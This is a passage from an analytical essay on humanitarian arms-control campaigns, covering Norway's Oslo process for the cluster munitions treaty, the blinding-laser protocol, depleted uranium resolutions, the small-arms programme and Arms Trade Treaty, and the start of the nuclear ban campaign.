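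The consensus rule does not seem to fully explain the CCW's failure to ban cluster munitions. Sweden gathered at least 25 governments behind a declaration calling for a ban on those that pose serious humanitarian hazards, but these governments made up less than a quarter of the CCW's membership and would have lost a majority vote too. More governments might have joined them if the CCW had decided by majority vote. Borrie also denies that the rule was the root cause, and blames the states that used the weapon for refusing to admit what it did to civilians. The rule still mattered because those states could hold off a ban by withholding their agreement, without having to win the argument about bomblets.

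### How Norway came to lead

Labour and two smaller parties won Norway's election in September 2005, and their coalition agreement promised to work for an international ban on cluster bombs. The new foreign minister was Jonas Gahr Støre, who as prime minister took up the issue of frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. He had headed the Norwegian Red Cross, whose staff had briefed him on cluster bombs. In March 2006 the foreign ministry set up a special project under Steffen Kongstad, a diplomat who had worked on the landmine treaty. Kongstad concluded from the Ottawa process that Norway would need committed partner governments and a campaign that could pressure other governments.

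The government was also embarrassed at home. Its army held 53,000 artillery shells filled with bomblets, which it called "cargo ammunition" and did not count as cluster munitions. In the spring of 2006, Tormod Strand, a reporter at the public broadcaster, and Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearing charity, showed that many of the shells contained the M-85, an Israeli-made bomblet that British forces had fired in Iraq. On 13 June the defence minister suspended use of the shells until the army had tested them.

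The army ran the tests in September, in perfect conditions and with excellent ammunition. Of 9,408 bomblets, 104 failed to explode, a rate of 1.1 per cent, which was above the government's limit of 1 per cent. By then Israel had used the M-85 in southern Lebanon. Ove Dullum, a physicist who worked on the tests, went there in October and argued with the head of the UN clearance operation about the failure rate, but conceded after walking the fields. He estimated that between 5 and 10 per cent of the M-85s had failed. A rule that allowed cluster munitions with a low failure rate in tests would therefore have allowed weapons that left several times as many live bomblets in practice.

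On 3 November 2006 Norway extended its suspension until states agreed an international ban. Then, on the second-to-last day of the review conference in Geneva, Støre announced that Norway would hold a conference in Oslo to begin work on the ban. The American delegation said it was "disappointed" and that going outside the CCW would weaken humanitarian law. The British, who had spent the week assembling the Geneva compromise, were angrier.

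### The war in Lebanon

The war that preceded Støre's announcement complicates the case for crediting Norway with the treaty. Israel and Hizbullah fought for 34 days in July and August 2006. Both used cluster munitions, and Israel fired most of its own in the last three days. Over the next two years, unexploded bomblets killed or injured 215 civilians in southern Lebanon. Campaigners thus had recent victims to point to, and proof that self-destruct fuses did not work, only months before Norway took up their cause and started a second negotiation. Virgil Wiebe, a law professor whom Borrie quotes, called the war "necessary but not sufficient" for Norway's initiative.

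But the war cannot explain why one forum succeeded and the other failed, because delegates in Geneva saw the same evidence first. The CCW's experts met for two weeks from late August, when families in southern Lebanon were still finding bomblets in their homes. The EU's joint statement did not mention Lebanon. Campaigners had to raise it at lunchtime in a side room, where Chris Clark, head of the UN clearance operation, showed slides of bomblets in trees and village centres. The talk impressed several delegations, including New Zealand's, but two months later the review conference still adopted the British text.

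The war probably affected when Norway acted and how many governments followed it. Norway had made its promise, set up its project and suspended use of its shells before the fighting began, and Borrie concludes that the war sped up a change already under way. Nobody can know how many governments would have come to Oslo without the war. Norwegian officials worried about attendance even with pictures from Lebanon on television.

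### From Oslo to Dublin

Kongstad hoped for about 30 governments at the Oslo conference on 22 and 23 February 2007, and 49 came. Norway particularly wanted Britain to attend so that other NATO members would feel comfortable attending too, and it seems not to have invited the United States. The Oslo Declaration committed governments to conclude by 2008 a treaty prohibiting cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Because it did not define unacceptable harm, the wording was open both to governments that wanted to ban all cluster munitions and to those that wanted to give up only old stock. Forty-six governments accepted it, several after frantic calls to their capitals, while Japan, Poland and Romania did not.

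After the conference, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru formed a core group. Norway wrote the first draft, which borrowed heavily from the landmine treaty, and the others revised it before Peru circulated it to the 68 states that met in Lima in May. At that meeting, France, Britain and others tried to move the definition of a cluster munition to the top of the agenda. The core group delayed that discussion because an early fight over exceptions could have split the process before affected countries had begun to speak up.

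The core group expected any government that wanted to keep a particular type of cluster munition to argue publicly that it was harmless enough, whereas in Geneva critics had been expected to show that a type was harmful. At a conference in Vienna in December 2007, Dullum and his co-authors from the campaign presented their findings on the M-85. Some officials complained about the sample, but none produced better data. Several NATO members had expected to keep bomblets with self-destruct fuses, and they had now lost their best argument for doing so.

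The final negotiation took two weeks in Dublin in May 2008. On 30 May, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which forbids members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer the weapon. The definition excludes some munitions that contain a few submunitions, each weighing more than 4 kilograms and equipped with sensors to find its target. Another article lets members join military operations with states that still use cluster munitions, and the campaign regarded it as a stain on the treaty. About a hundred governments sent delegations to Oslo for the signing on 3 December.

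Norway meets the five-part test of a state champion more fully than Canada did. It set a deadline, assembled a core group and paid for much of the work. It gave up its own shells and accepted American displeasure. It committed itself publicly, knowing that the largest military powers opposed a ban, and never made their presence a condition. Norway is weakest on the requirement of a specific rule, because it first sought a ban on weapons that cause unacceptable harm and specified which weapons only during the talks.

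### Geneva until 2011

Norway's initiative prompted the CCW's members to act. In June 2007 the United States, which had opposed any mandate on cluster munitions seven months earlier, said it would support negotiations, though it took no position on their outcome. In November the members agreed to "negotiate a proposal" that balanced military and humanitarian considerations, and they set aside seven weeks for it in 2008. Some observers saw this as a way to keep America's allies from defecting to a treaty made elsewhere. It also suited those allies, who could tell the United States that they had not abandoned the CCW.

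The negotiators missed their deadline at the end of 2008 but kept negotiating. The talks ended without result in late 2011, when more than 50 states, Borrie reports, refused to join a consensus on the draft. Most of them belonged to the Dublin treaty and thought the draft would undermine it. Thomas Nash, who had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition, celebrated the refusal in *We are all Costa Ricans today* (2011) as a case of the "big boys" not getting their way.

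In 2006 the consensus rule protected the states that used cluster munitions, but in 2011 supporters of the ban used the same rule to stop a weaker text. The collapse of 2011 therefore does not show that a veto defeated a ban, because most governments that wanted a ban already had one. The two forums can usefully be compared only from November 2006 to May 2008, and even then they were not independent, because the CCW probably would not have opened negotiations if Norway had not started its own.

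### What differed between the forums

| | CCW in Geneva | Norway's process |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Consensus | Chairs sought general agreement, but no state had a veto |
| Participants | All the largest users and producers | More than 100 states by the end, without the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel or Pakistan |
| Who set the text | Britain and the large military powers settled the 2006 mandate | The core group wrote and revised the draft |
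| Deadline | Missed in 2008 and then extended | End of 2008, which the negotiators met |
| Campaigners | Usually spoke at the end of a session, from the back of the room | Gave presentations, joined closed consultations and shared the podium |

The same organisations campaigned in both negotiations, often through the same individuals, so their skill cannot account for the difference, but their access might. In Geneva, people injured by bomblets attended only as guests of the campaign, and Borrie recalls an embarrassed silence among diplomats when the survivors spoke. In Norway's process, Handicap International organised a group of survivors who met delegations regularly in Dublin. At the Oslo conference, Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid showed delegates a film of a photographer counting unexploded M-85s as he walks through a Lebanese field. She later helped represent the campaign in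 small consultations on the most contentious article.

Access and text both depended on who was running the talks, and the absence of a veto depended partly on who had stayed away, so it is hard to say which row of the table mattered most. In Dublin, the conference's Irish president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, spent the last Tuesday in more than 30 separate meetings looking for a text that everyone could accept, and delegates adopted the treaty without a vote. But his team had already concluded that it would get a treaty with or without Britain. No chairman in Geneva could have thought that about a large military power, which suggests that the absence of a veto mattered here as it had for the landmine treaty.

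The most serious objection to the comparison is that governments chose their forum. Norway first invited states it expected to be sympathetic, and the strongest opponents declined to take part at any stage, which made it easier for the group to agree on a ban. On this reading, the two forums reached different outcomes only because the states in Norway's were more willing to accept a ban.

However, a fair number of governments took part in both forums, and some of them were initially unwilling to accept a broad ban. France had backed the weak British text in 2006. Germany wanted a definition that would have exempted its newer weapons. Japan said it needed cluster munitions to repel an invasion and refused to support the Oslo Declaration. All three accepted the treaty in Dublin, and Germany and Japan were among the first fifteen states to ratify it. These governments had the same weapons, stockpiles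 and alliance with the United States in both forums, which removes much of the problem of self-selection. Britain is the best-documented case.

### How Britain changed sides

In 2005 British officials told the CCW that no more than 1 per cent of their M-85 bomblets would fail. The army's tests gave a rate of 2.3 per cent, which the campaign group Landmine Action learned through a Freedom of Information Act request. In January 2007 Foreign Secretary Margaret Beckett accepted Støre's invitation to Oslo, but her letter insisted that Britain did not want to create a parallel track to the CCW. She underlined "not" and "parallel" by hand. Ministers were already divided. Hilary Benn, who ran the aid ministry, had questioned the weapon in a letter to cabinet colleagues that reached *The Times*. During the conference, he pressed them to accept the Oslo Declaration.

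In Dublin, Britain wanted a transition period during which it could keep its banned weapons, and explicit permission to host American bases that stored cluster munitions. Borrie thinks American diplomats had manufactured the issue of joint operations to slow their allies down, and finds support in diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published. On the night of 27 May, the British delegation dropped its demand on bases and accepted that it would get no transition period. The next day, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that he had told the delegation to support a ban on all cluster bombs, including those in British service.

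The political scientist Margarita Petrova explains the change in *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016). Rhetorical entrapment happens when a government uses humanitarian language for tactical reasons and its critics hold it to its words until it can no longer refuse without looking insincere. Britain had argued that its bomblets were reliable and therefore did little harm to civilians. That made reliability the test, which the bomblets then failed, first in trials and later in Lebanon. Normative enticement is the credit a government can expect for joining and helping to lead. In *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (2019), which covers both treaties, Petrova finds that support spread quickly despite American, Russian and Chinese opposition.

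The argument fits the British record well, but it is incomplete without the forum. Britain had said the same things in Geneva without committing itself to anything, because the talks there never reached a point at which it had to choose. The Dublin talks, by contrast, had a closing date. Borrie suspects that the government decided in the middle of the first week, when campaigners were giving the newspapers a story a day and Downing Street issued a statement that tied the prime minister to the talks. After that, Britain could either sign and claim some of the credit or walk out in front of the press.

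The evidence does not rule out a less flattering explanation, that Britain was bargaining. It got the article on joint operations, which its alliance with the United States most required, and then gave way on points it could live without. Brown's position at home may also have made a humanitarian success unusually attractive that week, a possibility Borrie raises to show how much luck was involved. Entrapment and bargaining are compatible, though, and both depended on a negotiation that Britain could not block.

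### Who did the work

Bolton and Nash (2010) use the cluster munition treaty as their example in *The Role of Middle Power-NGO Coalitions in Global Policy*. In their account, governments supply money, diplomatic support and access to the negotiations, while private groups supply research, technical knowledge, lobbying and publicity. Because such coalitions cannot coerce anyone, they do best when they change the terms of the debate, publish credible data and make opponents justify themselves. This fairly describes what happened to the M-85. Thomas Nash coordinated the campaign, so the article, like Borrie's history, is a participant's account.

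They also advise campaigners to keep some independence from the governments that fund them, but the cluster munitions case fits this advice less well. In early 2006 Kongstad thought the international campaign was too weak for the job. Norway went on to fund Handicap International's casualty survey and a post at the International Campaign to Ban Landmines devoted to cluster munitions. In the landmine case, an established campaign found a government to carry its demand into negotiations. On cluster munitions, Norwegian groups pushed their own government into the lead, but that government then helped to build the international campaign it needed. The number of active campaigners in 2008 would therefore partly reflect Norway's spending.

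Borrie declines to rank the causes. Lobbyists told him that lobbying had been decisive, diplomats credited diplomacy, and some participants thought the outcome depended entirely on Lebanon while others did not. The one factor nearly all of them mentioned was the importance of particular people, many of whom had worked on the landmine treaty. That experience is another reason for caution about the comparison, because Norway's officials and the campaigners had already seen a stand-alone process succeed, and governments deciding whether to follow them knew it could be done.

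### The treaty since 2008

The treaty came into force in August 2010. By July 2023, 111 states had ratified it, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Dissecting the Debate on Cluster Munitions* (2023), but Russia, Ukraine and the United States had not. That month the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine artillery shells filled with bomblets. Both sides in the war had already used cluster munitions. The treaty did not forbid the transfer because neither the United States nor Ukraine had joined it. Some governments and campaign groups criticised the decision, a few only indirectly.

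Borrie argued in 2009 that a ban could restrain even governments that did not join it, by making the weapon shameful to use, as the landmine treaty appeared to have done. The war in Ukraine counts against this, at least for states that believe they are fighting for survival or that do not care about the shame. Fear of Russia also limited membership from the start. Estonia and Finland told the closing session in Dublin that they would have to think carefully before joining, and neither has joined.

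Lithuania joined the treaty but later became the first state to withdraw from it. It had supported Sweden's declaration in Geneva in November 2006 and accepted the Oslo Declaration three months later. Its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect in March 2025. The government cited the threat from Russia, months before its neighbours used the same argument against the landmine treaty.

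## Blinding lasers, depleted uranium and small arms: where harm and outcome do not match

Landmines and cluster munitions had both maimed civilians, and in each case a government was willing to lead negotiations. The two treaties therefore cannot show whether a campaign can succeed when only one of these conditions is met. Blinding lasers, depleted uranium ammunition and small arms are better tests. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, when the weapon had hardly any victims. Small arms kill hundreds of thousands of people a year, yet a United Nations conference in 2001 produced only a political programme. Large majorities in the General Assembly oppose depleted uranium ammunition, but no treaty bans it.

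### Blinding lasers: Sweden and the Red Cross

A blinding laser burns the retina, often in a fraction of a second, because the eye focuses the beam onto it. Armies had used lasers since the 1960s to measure distances and guide bombs, and those lasers can also blind people by accident. By the early 1990s some companies were building lasers designed to target eyes or the sights and sensors that soldiers look through. The US Army's rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away.

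The attribute theory makes no clear prediction about blinding lasers. Blindness is a bodily injury that nearly everyone dreads, and the causal chain is very short. But the expected victims were soldiers, and almost none existed yet. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that the Red Cross counted an American soldier blinded in the Kuwaiti desert in 1991 among the first victims. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes the negotiations from inside the Red Cross's legal division. Many officials agreed that civilians needed protection but doubted that the law should limit what happens to soldiers in battle. Sceptics asked whether blinding a soldier wasn't better than killing him.

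Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). It tried again with Switzerland at an international Red Cross conference in 1986, and then twice at the United Nations. Most governments thought the weapon was science fiction. The Red Cross held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Laser engineers and eye specialists described the injury, and surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether existing law already forbade the weapon, but most wanted a new protocol to the CCW.

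The Red Cross had no victims of blinding lasers to photograph, so its 1994 brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. This supports the critics who say that activists partly create an issue's attributes, though the campaign did not invent the medical facts.

Lasers reached the CCW's agenda because of landmines. In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the convention, and nearly every government that supported the request wanted the conference to deal with mines. Sweden kept pressing until the letter proposing preparatory talks mentioned, in passing, "existing or future Protocols". By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken for a ban on blinding lasers. Only the United States opposed any protocol on the subject, but the consensus rule allowed it to block one.

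### Why the United States changed its policy

On 1 September 1995, three weeks before the review conference opened in Vienna, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the Pentagon would prohibit lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and support a treaty against them. Several earlier events contributed to the change. That spring the Chinese company Norinco had advertised a portable laser for injuring enemy soldiers' eyes. In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, some previously unknown. Senator Patrick Leahy, who had led the Senate's vote against exporting mines, and Representative Lane Evans then helped collect the signatures of 51 members of Congress. Some military commanders also had doubts, and Arkin reports that General Anthony Zinni had refused to let troops in Somalia dazzle people with experimental lasers.

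Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said afterwards that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The discomfort fits the attribute theory, but Keck and Sikkink's list does not include a lack of military need. Norinco's laser strengthened the military case for a ban, because a weapon that cheap would soon have reached America's enemies. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 paper by one of the main campaigners, says this reasoning helped persuade armed forces that they would be safer if nobody had blinding lasers than if everybody did.

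To secure American support, negotiators gave up the Red Cross's goal of outlawing blinding as a method of warfare. The protocol closely follows Perry's wording and forbids states only to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind the naked eye permanently. It exempts "incidental or collateral" blinding, including by lasers that soldiers aim at optical equipment. Ten states also wanted to forbid production, but four objected and the protocol does not mention it. Fifteen governments said they would have preferred a stricter protocol.

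Human Rights Watch suspected in 1995 that the Pentagon had worded its policy to protect all its existing programmes. But on 12 October the Pentagon announced that it was cancelling the most advanced of them, the army's rifle-mounted laser, which was expected to cost $250 million. Some people in the army still looked for a way around the protocol. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) describes an army legal memorandum that said states had meant to ban only the mass blinding of soldiers, not the blinding of individuals. Perry rejected that reading in May 1996. The protocol took effect in July 1998, and the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* lists 109 parties. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) reports that no state had used the weapon in war twenty years after the ban.

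### One conference, two weapons

The Vienna conference banned blinding lasers but postponed its decision on landmines after talks on them broke down. Delegates considered both weapons in the same weeks and under the same consensus rule, so we can compare different harms in the same setting, which we could not do with landmines and cluster munitions. If innocent victims and public attention decided such matters, landmines should have done better than lasers, because they had thousands of civilian victims and a large campaign against them.

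The main difference was how much the armed forces stood to lose. The large military powers insisted that they needed mines, but none of them defended blinding lasers in Vienna. Crootof, who disputes the laser ban's value as a model for autonomous weapons, argues that the ban succeeded because states gave up so little. They could still use lasers to aim, to dazzle and even to kill. Crootof lists twelve features that make a ban on a weapon more likely to succeed, such as the weapon being ineffective or armies having other ways to achieve the same end. One of them, "sufficient state commitment", nearly restates the result. Whether an army needs a weapon is easier to judge in advance, but the judgement that armies did not need blinding lasers still relies partly on hindsight. Peters quotes American military studies that called such lasers "highly effective force multipliers", and the US Army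 had signed a production contract only weeks before the Pentagon cancelled the programme.

On balance, the case counts against the attribute theory as Keck and Sikkink stated it, because the successful campaign was against the weapon with fewer and less innocent victims. A defender could answer that the injury was dreadful enough to make up for this, and that military usefulness is also a feature of the issue. The second answer is reasonable, but it changes the theory by adding what governments would lose to a list that had been about what victims suffer.

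The setting account better explains how lasers reached the agenda, since without Sweden's persistence the conference would probably have discussed only mines. But Sweden was not a full state champion. Although it demanded a specific rule, it relied on a conference that France had requested, and it never proposed to go on without the great powers. The consensus rule gave the one government openly opposed to a ban a great deal of control over the wording, but it did not prevent the ban once that government had changed its mind.

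### Depleted uranium: many votes and no negotiation

Depleted uranium is the dense metal left over when industry enriches uranium for reactors or bombs. Armies use it in shells that pierce tanks. Some of the metal burns on impact and leaves a fine dust that is weakly radioactive and can poison the kidneys. American and British forces fired such shells in Iraq in 1991, and NATO aircraft used them in the Balkans later in the decade.

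The International Coalition to Ban Uranium Weapons (ICBUW) has campaigned against depleted uranium shells since 2003. Belgium's parliament voted for the first national ban in 2007. Belgium had also been the first country to ban landmines, in 1995, and cluster munitions, in 2006. Canada soon took landmines into international negotiations, and Norway did the same for cluster munitions, but no government did so for depleted uranium.

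The General Assembly has instead adopted a series of resolutions. The UN General Assembly's *Effects of the use of armaments and ammunitions containing depleted uranium* (2024) passed by 152 votes to 4, with 30 abstentions and the United States, Britain, France and Israel voting against. It calls for more research and for states to share information, but does not ban firing the shells. It also asks the Secretary-General for another report in 2026, for which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2026) wrote to member states.

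The obvious explanation for the lack of a treaty is the dispute over whether depleted uranium causes illness. *The Health Hazards of Depleted Uranium Munitions*, a 2001 report by Britain's Royal Society, concluded that radiation from the dust would usually add too little to a soldier's risk of cancer to detect. At worst, even survivors in a vehicle hit by such a shell would face about twice the normal risk of dying of lung cancer. Governments still disagree. ICBUW's *Again great majority of UN Member States (152/4/30) in favor* (2025) summarises what six of them told the Secretary-General in 2024. Serbia described extensive contamination from the bombing of 1999, while Ukraine called Russia's warnings about the shells misinformation. ICBUW rejects Ukraine's view and insists that the risks are real.

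A doctor can see that a landmine caused an injury but cannot tell from examining a tumour whether a depleted uranium shell caused it. Campaigners would have to compare rates of illness among people with known exposure, which requires knowing where armies fired the shells. In its submission, Cuba called for the states that had used the weapon to supply this information urgently. The length of the causal chain therefore depends partly on politics, because the governments with the most to lose from an answer hold some of the evidence.

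The number of votes for the depleted uranium resolution is the best argument for the other explanation, the lack of a sponsor. Only 107 states adopted the cluster munition treaty in Dublin, and the United States wasn't among them. A government that wanted to repeat Norway's process would find more than enough sympathetic states, and ICBUW has already drafted a convention. But the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, puts the resolution forward, and none of its members has offered to host negotiations. Mexico told the UN Secretary-General that it wanted legally binding standards, and Qatar proposed to the UN that an intergovernmental group look into controls, but neither government called a conference of its own.

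Changes in the vote also suggest that the political setting matters. Finland, Iceland, New Zealand and Sweden supported the resolution in 2022 and abstained in 2024, though the text was the same and the medical evidence had hardly changed. Between the votes, Finland and Sweden joined NATO, and Britain and the United States gave Ukraine depleted uranium shells. ICBUW suspects that NATO and the war explain the abstentions. NATO membership cannot be the whole reason, because New Zealand is not a member, and Belgium and Norway are members but still voted in favour.

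A vote for more research commits a government to very little, so the 152 votes show less support for a ban than they seem to. A foreign minister who hosted a treaty conference would have to defend the science in front of the states that use the shells. Norway's experts could cite counts of unexploded bomblets in Vienna in 2007, but nobody has comparable figures for illness from depleted uranium. The case therefore supports the attribute theory somewhat better than its rival, provided that discouraging potential champions counts as one of the ways weak evidence can hold back a campaign under that theory. A defender of the setting account could fairly reply that this is untested, since no government has yet tried to negotiate a ban as a precaution and nobody knows how many others would follow.

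### How campaigners choose their causes

A cause can also fail before it reaches any foreign ministry, because the large campaigning organisations pass it over. The political scientist Charli Carpenter has studied this stage closely. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, the introduction to the 2014 book *"Lost" Causes*, Carpenter asks why campaigners set out to ban autonomous weapons that did not yet exist but not depleted uranium, which was said to harm thousands.

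Carpenter had given much of the answer in a 2011 article on weapons campaigns. Carpenter wrote in a summary on the academic blog Duck of Minerva that "it matters which organizations take up the issue". In disarmament, the main gatekeepers are the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, and their lack of interest in a cause discourages smaller groups from taking it up. Both worked for the ban on blinding lasers, but neither led a campaign against depleted uranium.

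In an earlier study, *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks*, Carpenter (2007) asked humanitarian workers about the stigma suffered by children born of wartime rape. Under the attribute theory, the issue should have done well because the victims were innocent, yet it had received little attention. The theory can partly explain this, since the stigma comes from a whole community and has no single culprit, but innocence alone was not enough to get the children onto the agenda.

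Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, widened the question to human security, a field that includes disarmament, human rights and humanitarian aid. They held focus groups with practitioners from powerful organisations central to the field's networks, and asked how such organisations select issues. The participants mentioned five kinds of factor: the people promoting an issue, the organisation that might adopt it, the wider political context, the attributes of the issue, and relations within the network. When they judged specific candidate issues, they brought up issue attributes and network relations much more consistently than the other three.

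*Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* argues that relations between organisations help to shape how people see an issue's attributes. A cause may seem too complicated, for example, until a respected organisation takes it up and finds a simple way to describe it. If so, counting how often people mention attributes will overstate how much the attributes matter by themselves, and the counts support the attribute theory over political opportunity less strongly than they first seem to.

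The focus groups have other limits as a test of the two explanations. They record the reasons practitioners give, and few people will tell a room of colleagues that they chose a cause to please a donor. Participants who compare several causes at one sitting will talk about how the causes differ, so they may say less about the political context, much of which is the same for all of them. Organisations outside the centre might also describe the process differently. Most importantly, the study is about campaigners' choices, so it cannot show why governments later sign a treaty or refuse to.

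Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think Carpenter credits the large organisations with too much control. In their account, the professionals who move between campaigns also shape the agenda, and a new campaign often starts when an old one ends and frees its staff. They also describe organisations that compete to be first on an issue and launch campaigns without the money or political support to win. Like Carpenter, they think the victims' suffering is only part of what puts a weapon on the agenda.

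### Small arms: a huge harm without a simple demand

Small arms, which include pistols, rifles and machine guns, easily got onto the agenda. Around the time of the 2001 conference, the usual estimate was that they killed about 500,000 people a year. Later estimates were lower but still in the hundreds of thousands. Many of the dead are civilians, and a bullet's effect on the body is as obvious as a landmine's.

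Small arms campaigners have difficulty deciding whom to blame and what to ask for. The person who fires the gun is usually already breaking the law, while the manufacturer and the government that allowed the export may be decades and several owners removed. Police forces, armies and hunters own the same guns lawfully, so campaigners could not demand a ban. The International Action Network on Small Arms, which hundreds of groups joined from the late 1990s, asked for many things, including better-guarded stockpiles and stricter gun laws. It also faced organised opponents, including the National Rifle Association, the American gun owners' lobby, which was accredited at the United Nations.

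The conference met in New York in July 2001 and made decisions by consensus. On the first day John Bolton, speaking for the United States, ruled out limits on civilian ownership and any ban on supplying arms to groups other than governments. African countries, which had suffered most from such supplies, held out for both measures until the last night and then gave way. Governments agreed on a Programme of Action for marking weapons, keeping records and destroying surplus stocks, but it is not legally binding. The conference's president, Camilo Reyes of Colombia, publicly regretted that one state's concerns had kept both measures out.

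The consensus rule and American policy explain better than the attribute theory why the conference could not adopt even the two measures that most governments present would have accepted. A defender of the attribute theory would be right that the harm lacked a culprit and a one-line message, but this doesn't explain why measures with that much support failed.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

Campaigners then chose a narrower demand. In 2003 Amnesty International, Oxfam and the small-arms network started the Control Arms campaign for a treaty on exports, an idea that Óscar Arias, the former president of Costa Rica, had promoted with other Nobel laureates since the 1990s. Britain's foreign secretary, Jack Straw, backed it in 2004. Two years later Britain joined Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan and Kenya in writing the General Assembly resolution that began work on the treaty. These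 seven states acted as its core group.

| Date | Body | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2001 | Small-arms conference | Consensus | Programme of Action, not legally binding |
| December 2006 | General Assembly | Majority | 153 to 1 to begin work on an arms trade treaty; the United States votes against |
| July 2012 | First treaty conference | Consensus | No agreement; the United States and then Russia ask for more time |
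| 28 March 2013 | Second treaty conference | Consensus | Iran, North Korea and Syria block the text |
| 2 April 2013 | General Assembly | Majority | 154 to 3 to adopt the treaty, with 23 abstentions |

American policy changed after Barack Obama took office in 2009. His administration agreed to negotiate, but only if the conference worked by consensus, and the co-authors accepted the condition. When three governments used the rule to block the text in March 2013, supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later. Russia, China and India abstained.

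Those five days give the clearest evidence in any of the arms cases so far that the forum matters. The harm, the campaigners and the text stayed the same, and only the decision rule changed. The General Assembly votes by majority, so the co-authors could escape the veto without a stand-alone process outside the United Nations.

But the consensus rule had already shaped the text, since negotiators had spent years making it acceptable to the largest exporters. The treaty covers tanks, aircraft and warships as well as small arms, but it bans no weapon and does not regulate domestic gun ownership. A state may not export arms if it knows that they will be used for genocide or certain war crimes. In other cases it must assess the risk of serious abuse and refuse if the risk is "overriding", a word that leaves governments much room for judgement.

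A defender of the attribute theory can point out that the demand had also changed since 2001. Campaigners had replaced a long list of measures against guns with a demand about sales to people who commit atrocities, for which the exporting government is clearly to blame. This change probably helped to win over ministers such as Straw, but it cannot explain the difference between 28 March and 2 April.

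Britain and its partners meet most of the criteria for a state champion. They demanded a treaty, recruited other governments and got the General Assembly to convene talks with a closing date. This required little sacrifice from them, since Britain already controlled its arms exports and its arms industry supported the treaty. It is less certain how far they would have gone without the great powers. They waited in July 2012 when the United States asked for more time, and went ahead in 2013 over the objections of Iran, North Korea and Syria, when the United States voted with them.

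The United States signed the treaty in 2013 but never ratified it, and President Donald Trump withdrew American support in 2019. The United States has also stopped backing the 2001 programme. Japan, Colombia and South Africa sponsor a resolution on illicit small arms, which the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted without a vote from 2022 to 2025. On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 178 to 1 for the resolution, with only the United States against, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対*, 2026).

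## Nuclear weapons: Norway gives up the role of sponsor and Austria takes it

Canada and Norway supported the landmine and cluster-munition treaties through to signing. Norway also helped start the campaign that produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but it withdrew its support before negotiations began and has never joined the treaty. Other governments completed the treaty in 2017, so the case is a rare chance to see what happens when a campaign loses its sponsor.

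### What Norway did before the change of government

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France may keep nuclear weapons for now but must pursue negotiations on disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire them. At the 2010 review conference, the members agreed by consensus to express "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". No agreed NPT document since the treaty's preamble had explicitly addressed those consequences. Alexander Kmentt, the diplomat who organised Austria's part in the later campaign, writes in *The development of the international initiative on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons* (2015) that some governments treated the statement as a mandate to act, while the nuclear powers had apparently seen it as a routine concession.

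In February 2010 Jonas Gahr Støre, then Norway's foreign minister, argued in a speech published as *Disarmament* (2010) that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions held lessons for nuclear disarmament, though he acknowledged "critical differences". Egeland (2019), in *Oslo's "New Track"*, uses interviews and internal foreign ministry papers to argue that a new legal instrument outlawing nuclear weapons was a key aim of Norway's Labour-led coalition from 2010. Egeland is responding to critics who say that radicals hijacked a campaign that was never meant to produce a ban.

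Ministry papers written at the time are good evidence against those critics, whose account would mean that Norway never sponsored a ban and had nothing to abandon. But Norway did not campaign openly for a nuclear ban in those years, as it had for a ban on cluster munitions, and it offered neither a draft nor a deadline. On the five-part test of a state champion, it had begun to recruit partners and spend money but had not yet publicly demanded a ban.

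In 2011 Norway's foreign ministry gave 24 million kroner to the International Law and Policy Institute (ILPI), a new private institute in Oslo, for disarmament work. The news site NewsInEnglish.no reports that the ministry allocated the money four days after the application arrived, and that parliament later asked why. In a progress report, ILPI listed the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of private groups, among the partners of its nuclear weapons project. ICAN got almost 90 per cent of its budget from Norwegian aid, according to Development Today's *How Norway crippled Nobel laureate ICAN by cutting vital funding* (2017).

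The diplomacy became public in the spring of 2012, at an NPT meeting in Vienna. Norway joined fifteen other governments in a statement on the humanitarian side of nuclear disarmament and announced it would host a conference on the subject. At the same meeting, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War presented a study of how even a limited nuclear war could cut food production and starve people far from the fighting.

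Delegates from 127 countries attended a conference in Oslo on 4 and 5 March 2013. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT stayed away. Espen Barth Eide, who had succeeded Støre as foreign minister, said in summary that the experts' evidence showed no government or international body could cope with the emergency after a nuclear explosion, and that the effects would cross borders. Before the delegates left, Mexico offered to host a second conference.

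### Mexico and Austria take over

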